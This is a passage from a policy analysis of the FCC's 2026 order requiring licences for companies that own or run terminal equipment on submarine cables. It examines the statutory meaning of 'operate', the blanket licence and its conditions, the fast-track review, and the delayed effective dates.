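NTIA thought the FCC could get most of the security with less burden. In a letter of 27 February 2026, it suggested limiting a new rule by exempting existing arrangements, asking for a notice instead of a licence, or creating a "safe harbor" for trusted vendors. Broadband Breakfast reported that NTIA also wanted a formal agreement between the two agencies on cables, and at least one exercise in which companies and officials would rehearse their response to a cable emergency. NTIA hoped such exercises would reveal gaps in how the parties share information about threats.

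The FCC rejected all three limits, but it came closer to the first than its language suggests. It said that exempting existing arrangements would not by itself protect national security. Yet if the Singapore company had installed its equipment before the new rule, it could have kept it under either NTIA's exemption or the FCC's draft. Under the draft, though, the FCC would require the company to report and could revoke its licence.

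A notice would have told the FCC about the April resale but, like the coalition's version of the idea, would not have stopped it.

The idea of trusted vendors is harder to dismiss. NCTA, the cable industry's trade group, proposed something similar, with lighter duties for American-owned operators that have no reportable ties to an adversary. The Virginia company would probably qualify. Even if it were exempt from licensing, the Singapore company would still need its own licence. The FCC would mainly lose the Virginia company's yearly capacity report, from which it might first have learned of the resale. It could have kept that report and dropped most of the other duties.

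The FCC called it premature to treat owners differently, including by exempting some, before it had collected its data. This is somewhat odd, because the FCC thought it already knew enough to license everybody. Light initial conditions make the choice easier to defend, but trusted companies are still burdened by the FCC's delay in collecting the data.

The FCC also refused to exempt equipment on domestic cables, such as those between the mainland and Hawaii. NCTA argued that this equipment posed no meaningful risk when American companies ran it. The FCC replied that an adversary-controlled company could own terminal equipment on a domestic cable too, or work for the company that did. That reply answers a request to exempt all domestic cables, but it is weaker against NCTA's request, which covered only companies without ties to an adversary.

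The FCC could also have closed the resale gap by requiring licensees to put the ban into their contracts and make their customers pass it on to every later buyer. The draft order does this for companies on the Covered List, and the FCC called the method "reasonable and practical". But the FCC expressly declined to extend it to other adversary-controlled companies, including the Singapore company in the example.

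The passages on this choice do not explain it. One likely reason is that anyone can check a name against a published list, while finding a 12% stake behind several holding companies takes investigation. The coalition had asked the FCC to let licensees rely on what other companies told them about their owners, and the FCC refused. A wider ban would therefore have made every cable owner responsible for investigating companies it had no direct contract with. A licence puts the duty on the company that knows its own shareholders, although that company may also have the most reason to lie about them.

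### What it means to "operate" a cable

The industry's legal objection would matter even if everyone agreed that the gap was dangerous. Under the Cable Landing License Act of 1921, "No person shall land or operate in the United States any submarine cable" without a licence, if the cable connects the country to a foreign one or links parts of the country. The Act does not define "land" or "operate", so a company that only runs terminal equipment needs a licence under it only if one of those words covers what the company does.

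The coalition told the FCC that "in no sense" do customers with their own equipment land or operate a cable. The technology trade group ITI wanted to limit licences to companies with "material operational control or system management authority". Broadband Breakfast reported that INCOMPAS argued the Act's plain language excludes passive buyers of capacity and equipment owners who do not run the cable. On this reading, the operator is whoever runs the shared system, including the power feed and the repeaters, and a customer with its own transponders is a user.

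The FCC began with the definition of "operate" in the 1921 *Webster's Home, School, and Office Dictionary*, which was "to cause to perform certain work", with a machine as the example. An unlit fibre does no work, and the terminal equipment makes it carry messages. The FCC concluded that the Act covers anyone who operates any part of a cable's infrastructure or any of its functions.

The dictionary supports the first step better than the second. If 16 tenants in a mill each run a loom from the same drive shaft, each tenant operates a loom, but most people would say that somebody else operates the mill. The FCC needs a customer that runs a fibre pair and its equipment to count as operating the "submarine cable" in the Act. Team Telecom came close to saying that it does when it warned that adversary-controlled companies "may effectively operate a cable" while escaping the licensing rules, but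 the word "effectively" leaves the legal question open.

The FCC also relied on the Act's legislative history. A bill introduced in the Senate in 1920 would have required a licence only to land a cable. The 1921 Act also required one to operate a cable, and a House committee recommended changing the bill's title to match. Earlier federal law had protected cables from damage without otherwise regulating how companies ran them. This history is good evidence that Congress meant "operate" to cover something beyond bringing a cable ashore.

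It does not show that Congress meant to license people who operate only part of a cable. The FCC said that Congress saw the operation of a cable "holistically", but that could equally support the industry, because if Congress thought of a cable as one thing, it may also have thought of its operator as one company or group. The House report referred to removing cables that were "being operated in violation" of the law, and removing a whole cable would be an odd way to deal with one customer's transponders.

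Two other points help the FCC. The Act exempts cables that lie wholly within the continental United States, "including both terminals", so Congress seems to have thought of the terminals as part of the cable. Cables in 1921 also carried telegraph messages, and staff at each end worked the instruments that sent and received them. People at the time would have readily recognized that work as operating a cable. But the same company normally had both the instruments and the cable, so Congress had no need to consider what would happen if different companies had them.

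The FCC's own definition gives its position less support. In August 2025 it defined a "submarine cable system" to include terminal equipment, and in the draft it said that its reading of the Act was consistent with this definition. NASCA replied that the equipment's owner does not operate the cable "irrespective of how the Commission chose to define a system". NASCA's argument is stronger, because an agency can't expand an Act of Congress by writing a broad definition into its own rules.

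### The dark fibre cases

Two court decisions about telephone networks on land support the FCC's use of "operate". The more important one, a 2012 case, concerned Verizon in Pennsylvania. Under an FCC rule, whether Verizon still had to rent parts of its network to competitors depended partly on how many rival carriers had fibre in a Verizon exchange. A rival counted only if it operated "a fiber-optic cable or comparable transmission facility".

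Some of the rivals owned no fibre. They held other companies' dark fibre under IRUs and lit it with their own equipment, much like the Virginia company in the example. Pennsylvania's utility commission argued that these rivals shouldn't count. The Third Circuit appeals court (2012) asked the FCC for its view, and the FCC urged it to count them. According to the FCC's draft order, the court agreed that a carrier that lights dark fibre with its own equipment operates it.

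In the other case, a federal court in Indiana held in 2009 that a carrier must have "some level of control or management" over a fibre-optic cable or facility to operate it. A company that lights a fibre pair and monitors it from its own control room meets that test for the pair.

The facts of the Pennsylvania case are close to a dark fibre customer's position on a subsea cable, but both courts were interpreting an FCC regulation, not the 1921 Act. Courts have traditionally given agencies more leeway with their own regulations than with Acts of Congress. The regulation also contains the phrase "or comparable transmission facility", which is absent from the 1921 Act and makes it easier to include somebody who runs only some of the strands. The Pennsylvania decision is unpublished, so it would carry limited weight even within the same circuit.

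### How a court might decide

Until 2024, a court faced with an unclear statute would usually accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide the best reading themselves, though they can still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently since around the time Congress passed the law.

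The FCC has no such history. It had not required licences from these companies under its 2001 rules, and in August 2025 it again declined to require them, though it tentatively concluded that it had the power. In the draft order, it said that the statute was the same as 20 years earlier and that technology had changed. An old law can apply to new machines, but the sharp rise in demand for cables, which the FCC also mentioned, can't change what "operate" meant in 1921.

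The FCC seems to have prepared for judges who interpret the Act for themselves. In the August order, it argued with the telecom company Lumen over whether a cable between two places in the same state needs a licence. Both sides claimed to have the "best reading" of the Act, and the FCC pointed out that Congress could have written a narrower rule if it had wanted one. The FCC used the same argument against the industry's reading of "operate", saying that the Act doesn't limit the word to companies that manage the whole cable. That is true, but the Act also doesn't mention operating part of a cable.

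A court would probably also ask how far the FCC's reading extends. If operating any function of a cable requires a licence, a contractor that monitors the repeaters or a company that maintains the power feed might need one. The FCC could answer that terminal equipment is different because it turns the fibre into a communications link. A narrower rule based on that function would be easier to defend than the broad statement in the draft.

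The FCC's case is strongest for a company that lights a whole fibre pair, runs the equipment at both ends and sells capacity to others. Such a company does nearly everything a small cable operator does, apart from maintaining the undersea cable. The case is less certain for a tenant that uses only part of a fibre pair's spectrum, especially if the pair's owner controls the power and can disconnect the tenant.

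The FCC's case is weakest for a company that owns terminal equipment, leases it to somebody else and keeps no login. The Act requires a licence to operate a cable, not to own equipment. The FCC assumes that the owner keeps some control, but this depends on the lease. In August 2025 the agency stopped requiring licences from companies that own a landing station but don't control it. It argued that terminal equipment is different because its owner can reach the traffic, but this may not be true under some leases.

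A judge could therefore uphold the licence requirement for operators and strike it down for passive owners. That would leave most of the protection in place, since the operator is usually the one that could harm the traffic. National security would probably make a court cautious about overruling the FCC, and courts have upheld its decisions to revoke the authorisations of China Telecom's and China Unicom's American subsidiaries. But those companies already held FCC authorisations, while this dispute is about whether a company needs the FCC's permission at all.

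The adopted order kept the finding that the FCC has this power, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*. The draft also contained a fallback. If equipment owners turned out not to be operators under the Act, the FCC would require cable licensees to track them and seek approval before letting them on the cable. This would be legally safer because the FCC would be setting conditions for companies that undoubtedly need a licence.

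If the industry won in court on the meaning of "operate", the FCC could fall back on indirect regulation, making cable owners police other companies' terminal equipment. Cable owners might like that even less. INCOMPAS (2026) objected to such policing in its August comments because the FCC already had "direct regulatory and enforcement authority" over those companies. INCOMPAS had denied that authority in December, but this was not necessarily a concession, since by August it was responding to rules that the FCC had adopted.

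## What the FCC decided and what followed

The FCC agreed with Anthropic on the main question and decided to license companies that own or run terminal equipment. Chairman Brendan Carr and Commissioners Gomez and Trusty approved the order on 25 June 2026 (FCC, 2026). But the agency postponed a decision on the kind of extra safeguard Anthropic had proposed. A month later it postponed the licence too, without setting a new date.

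The details below come from the draft of 4 June, which the FCC could change before the vote. The adopted order kept the main parts. Akin and Greenberg Traurig both describe the blanket licence in their summaries of the order, and Greenberg Traurig also describes a fast track for new cables. The FCC may have changed smaller points, including how it quoted Anthropic.

### How the FCC used Anthropic's letter

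The FCC counted 12 comments, 7 replies and 18 ex parte filings on its August 2025 proposal, and Anthropic's letter was one of the 18. In the draft, the FCC listed the four threats Anthropic had described twice, once to explain why it needed authority over equipment owners and again to justify the licence. It also used Anthropic's warning about powering down AI infrastructure to support a separate ban on new contracts that would let companies on the Covered List install terminal equipment.

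The FCC repeated these claims without testing them. In those passages it did not consider the two points on which Anthropic's engineering arguments were most open to challenge: whether an attacker would need a router to throttle traffic, and whether customers could protect their data by encrypting it first.

Anthropic probably made little difference to the outcome. The FCC had proposed the licence five months before Anthropic wrote, and Team Telecom had already made the central argument, that a hostile company could run equipment without review. Anthropic mainly gave the FCC a reason to connect the licence with AI. But the FCC deferred any additional requirements on AI and cables, and none of the licence's conditions treats AI traffic differently.

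The coalition's letter was even less likely to change the result. The FCC needed the State Department's approval for the blanket licence, and the department had given it on 6 May 2026, three weeks before the coalition wrote.

Akin's summary suggests that the adopted order kept Anthropic's list, or something like it. According to Akin, equipment owners can affect a cable system by "physically disrupting and manipulating the cables and the data carried thereon". The FCC's draft had grouped Anthropic's claims under similar headings. But Akin's wording also covers harm to the cables themselves, and the coalition's argument from separation is strong against that sort of claim.

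### Who gets the blanket licence

A company that doesn't already have to hold an ordinary cable licence will need this one if it owns or runs terminal equipment on a cable that lands in the United States. It will get the licence without applying. If the Virginia company in the earlier example lit its fibre pair with its own equipment, it would hold a licence from the day the rule took effect. A company that bought its first terminal equipment a year later would hold one from the date of purchase.

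The exclusions apply only to new equipment. The FCC excluded the same companies that its August 2025 order presumptively bars from new cable licences, such as those under a foreign adversary's control. It also excluded companies that had committed certain offences in the past 20 years, such as intentionally breaking the Cable Landing License Act or making false statements about national security. An excluded company can still apply for an individual licence, but the FCC will presume that it should refuse.

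"New" means new to the company, so an excluded company can't avoid the rule by buying second-hand equipment. But the blanket licence covers equipment an excluded company already has, so a company controlled by the Chinese government could automatically receive a US cable licence.

The draft is unclear about the cut-off date. The FCC sometimes refers to the effective date of the order and sometimes to the effective date of the new rules. These dates differ, because the order took general effect on 25 September 2026 but the licensing rule did not. Suppose an adversary-controlled company installed terminal equipment in Los Angeles that November. If the September date counts, the equipment is new and the company will need an individual licence for it. If the licensing rule's later date counts, the company can keep the equipment and file a yearly report. The FCC has good reason to prefer the September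 date, since the later one would let companies avoid the licence requirement by installing equipment quickly.

The coalition had pointed out that, even with a blanket licence, the FCC would "still need to root out bad actors" to exclude them. The FCC replied that it only needed a clear standard and didn't have to name each company in advance, and it left companies to classify themselves.

This is a weakness, because a company that hides its owners can behave as if it had the licence without any official examining it first. An individual application would give Team Telecom a chance to ask questions. But if every operator had to apply, the FCC would lose most of the savings it used to defend the blanket licence. The rule gives the FCC a stronger legal position once it finds a hostile company but does only a little to help find one.

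### What the licence requires

The licence comes with eight conditions. Most are general, such as the requirements to obey FCC rules and to accept that the agency can revoke the licence after notice and a chance for a hearing. None specifically forbids a holder from slowing down or reading its customers' traffic. Two conditions require regular work from every holder.

One is the yearly capacity report that ordinary licensees and telecom carriers already file. For each deal in fibre pairs or spectrum, the holder must name the cable and landing points and say whether it owns or controls terminal equipment at either end. The Virginia company would have to disclose that it had resold capacity to the Singapore company, a fact it could otherwise keep private. The FCC can share the data with Team Telecom, Homeland Security and the State Department.

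The other is a security plan for the holder's equipment, which must address remote access, physical access and risks from suppliers. The holder doesn't have to submit the plan or certify that it exists, but must produce it if the FCC asks. NCTA, the cable television and internet trade group, had warned that handing over such plans could expose sensitive information even if the FCC kept them confidential. The FCC answered that it already receives tens of thousands of confidential filings a year from communications companies.

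Some holders must also file a yearly report on their links to foreign adversaries. The requirement covers adversary-controlled companies that kept their old equipment, as well as American companies that use anything on the Covered List or have their equipment run from an adversary country. They must state where the equipment is, whether an outside firm manages it, and whether they lease, sell, share or swap any capacity. Team Telecom gets a copy. FDD had wanted every licensee to file the report, but the FCC did not require that. The coalition thought the report duplicated a similar one for cable owners, but the FCC expected little overlap and decided that companies meeting the criteria for both should file both.

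Anthropic had less success with its proposal for extra requirements on outside contractors. The FCC adopted strict contractor rules for companies with ordinary cable licences but deferred them for holders of the blanket licence, as the table shows.

| Requirement in the June 2026 draft | Ordinary cable licence | Blanket licence |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly capacity report | Yes | Yes |
| Security plan | Yes, and the holder must certify it | Yes, without a certificate |
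| No new contracts with service providers under adversary control | Yes | Deferred |
| No added equipment from makers under adversary control | Yes, including equipment that customers add | Deferred |
| FCC approval before transferring the licence | Yes | Deferred |

The Virginia company could hire a Chinese-controlled firm to log in and manage its terminal equipment, although a cable owner could not sign such a contract for its own system. The Virginia company would have to file the yearly report on foreign adversaries if the firm ran the equipment from Beijing, but having the firm's staff work from Frankfurt would not by itself trigger the report. The FCC therefore left open the gap that Anthropic had described.

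The ban on service providers goes further for cable owners than the coalition wanted. It covers any firm that can access the cable system from an adversary country, even if no adversary owns the firm. Cable owners can keep existing contracts until they expire but can't extend them. The FCC exempted ships that repair and maintain the undersea part of a cable because few such ships exist. The coalition and Homeland Security had both asked for this exemption. The cable owner must report each use of an otherwise banned provider within 30 days, including how many of the crew come from adversary countries.

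The FCC also rejected the coalition's request to limit the equipment ban to "communications equipment", saying this would leave out power feed equipment, which "could turn off the cable system". The ban is a better safeguard than the licence against someone powering down a cable, because the power feed's manufacturer might have built in a way to switch it off.

### The fast track

The coalition had asked for faster approval of new cables, and on this issue the FCC gave the industry much of what it wanted. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) presented the fast track as the main achievement and the equipment licence as "one other security point of note". He promised a "glide path" to companies that adopt strong security standards.

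An application that meets ten standards will normally skip Team Telecom's review. The applicant must have a record of earlier applications and be in good standing under a security agreement, so newcomers apparently still face a full review. It must show that no foreign adversary has a stake in the cable, lends to it or supplies its senior officials. It must also accept incident reporting and outside audits. Analysys Mason had recommended a broadly similar "frequent flier" programme to the coalition.

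One standard closes the resale gap on fast-tracked cables. The applicant must bar its customers from making new capacity deals with adversary-controlled companies, so the Virginia company could not resell spectrum on such a cable to the Singapore company. The FCC had refused to impose this requirement on every cable owner, but it made it a condition of a quicker decision.

The time saved could be considerable. NTIA told the FCC that, for six recent applications, an average of 22 days passed between referral and the start of the initial review. A review that then used all of its official 210 days would end at least 232 days after referral. The 22-day wait is much shorter than the complaints in the coalition's study suggest. The sample is small, but it indicates that the agencies had begun to fix part of the problem before the FCC acted.

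### What it might cost

In the paragraphs that grant the licence, the FCC argued that the security benefits justified the paperwork, but it gave no dollar figure for the cost. It left the fuller comparison of costs and benefits to a separate regulatory analysis.

The total cost depends on the number of operators, which the FCC did not know. If, for example, the reports and the security plan cost each operator $50,000 a year, fifty operators would spend $2.5 million a year and a thousand would spend $50 million.

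In August 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the order as a "major rule". A rule usually gets that label because officials expect it to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. The label applies to the whole order, including the fast track, so it doesn't mean that licensing terminal equipment would cost that much. GAO assessed whether the FCC had followed the required procedures, not whether the licence is worth its cost.

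### What took effect and what did not

When the FCC published the final rules on 27 July 2026, it set 25 September as the general effective date. But it delayed indefinitely nearly everything that Anthropic and the coalition had argued about. The delayed parts include:

- the change to section 1.70003 that requires equipment owners to hold a licence and grants the blanket licence
- the yearly report on foreign adversaries for equipment owners, in section 1.70018
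- the bans on adversary-controlled equipment makers and service providers
- the change to section 1.40001 that creates the fast track.

Based on a comparison with the draft, the parts left to take effect in September appear to have been mostly definitions and a rule letting the FCC share confidential filings with other federal agencies. The coalition's members therefore had to wait for their fast track, as Anthropic did for the licence.

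An earlier version of Section 1.70003, which covers ordinary cable licensees, took effect on 8 July 2026. The FCC delayed only the change that would add equipment owners.

The delay is routine, because a federal agency generally needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before it can require companies to file new reports. OMB approved the delayed parts of the August 2025 order on 26 June 2026, according to the FCC (2026), and they took effect 11 months after the commissioners had adopted them. At the same pace, the equipment licence would start in late May 2027. It was probably not yet in force in early December 2026, which left the 2025 contract ban, with its resale gap, as the main barrier to hostile operators.

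### The argument over who should police the equipment

Along with the order, the FCC asked what further conditions it should place on cable licensees, including owners of terminal equipment. Comments were due on 26 August 2026, and the draft timetable allowed replies until 25 September.

FDD filed on 17 August, arguing that the FCC had only "partially expanded" its rules to equipment owners (FDD, 2026). FDD wanted cable licensees to make sure that anyone with terminal equipment on their cables met strict national security standards. Cable owners would write the standards into their contracts, and other federal agencies could review the terms. FDD argued that this would also cover subcontractors and companies that lease equipment.

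The plan is faster because a cable owner could disconnect a customer for breaking its contract, while the FCC has to give notice, offer a hearing and get the State Department's approval before it revokes a licence. The plan could also deal with the Virginia company's Chinese-controlled contractor, if the standards covered contractors.

But a cable owner may compete with its customers. If a cloud company owned a cable and a rival ran its own equipment on one fibre pair, the owner would have to inspect its rival's security and decide whether to cut it off. Disconnecting a reseller would also disconnect all of its customers, including those that had done nothing wrong. Those customers could include AI companies, which the rule was meant to protect.

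INCOMPAS (2026), which filed nine days after FDD, opposed this kind of policing. It also asked the FCC to clarify who and what the new blanket licence covers, and to avoid regulating the same thing twice.

The request for clarity was reasonable. The Submarine Cable Coalition, which supported blanket licensing, had wanted a separate class of licence for terminal equipment. The FCC refused and made the blanket licence a form of cable landing licence, so a company with one rack of equipment becomes a "cable landing licensee", and it may be hard to tell which of the FCC's other rules for licensees apply to it. For example, in January 2026 the FCC adopted rules that make many of the companies it regulates declare whether a foreign adversary controls them. In the June draft, the FCC told its Office of International Affairs to work out later how those rules would apply to equipment owners.

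### The survey

INCOMPAS also wanted the FCC to hold off on related requirements until it finished its one-time survey. The FCC's August 2025 order requires cable licensees to report, among other things, how many companies own or run terminal equipment on their cables, who those companies are, and the licensees' own use of Covered List equipment and of service providers under a foreign adversary's control. The FCC said it would use the answers to decide whether equipment owners should face any of the conditions it had deferred. It authorized its international office to propose and adopt changes afterwards.

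Counting the operators before adding to their duties makes sense, but the survey may miss those that worry the security agencies most, because the FCC will send it to cable licensees, not their customers. In the earlier example, the cable owner would name the Virginia company and might never have heard of the Singapore company. The capacity reports required under the blanket licence would be a better source, since the Virginia company would have to file one. The FCC can't collect those reports from that company until the licence takes effect, so holding the licence back until the survey is done would delay the better data.

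### The chance of a lawsuit

Companies usually have 60 days after publication to ask a federal appeals court to review an FCC rule. Counting from 27 July, that period ended on 25 September 2026. It is unclear whether anyone filed a challenge.

A company could still dispute the FCC's authority later. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a trial court hearing a civil enforcement case does not have to accept an agency's reading of the law. If the government sued a company for running terminal equipment without a licence, the company could argue that it did not "operate" a cable under the 1921 Act. Most operators would have little reason to risk a lawsuit, since they would receive the licence automatically, but a company that the FCC had excluded would have much more to gain.
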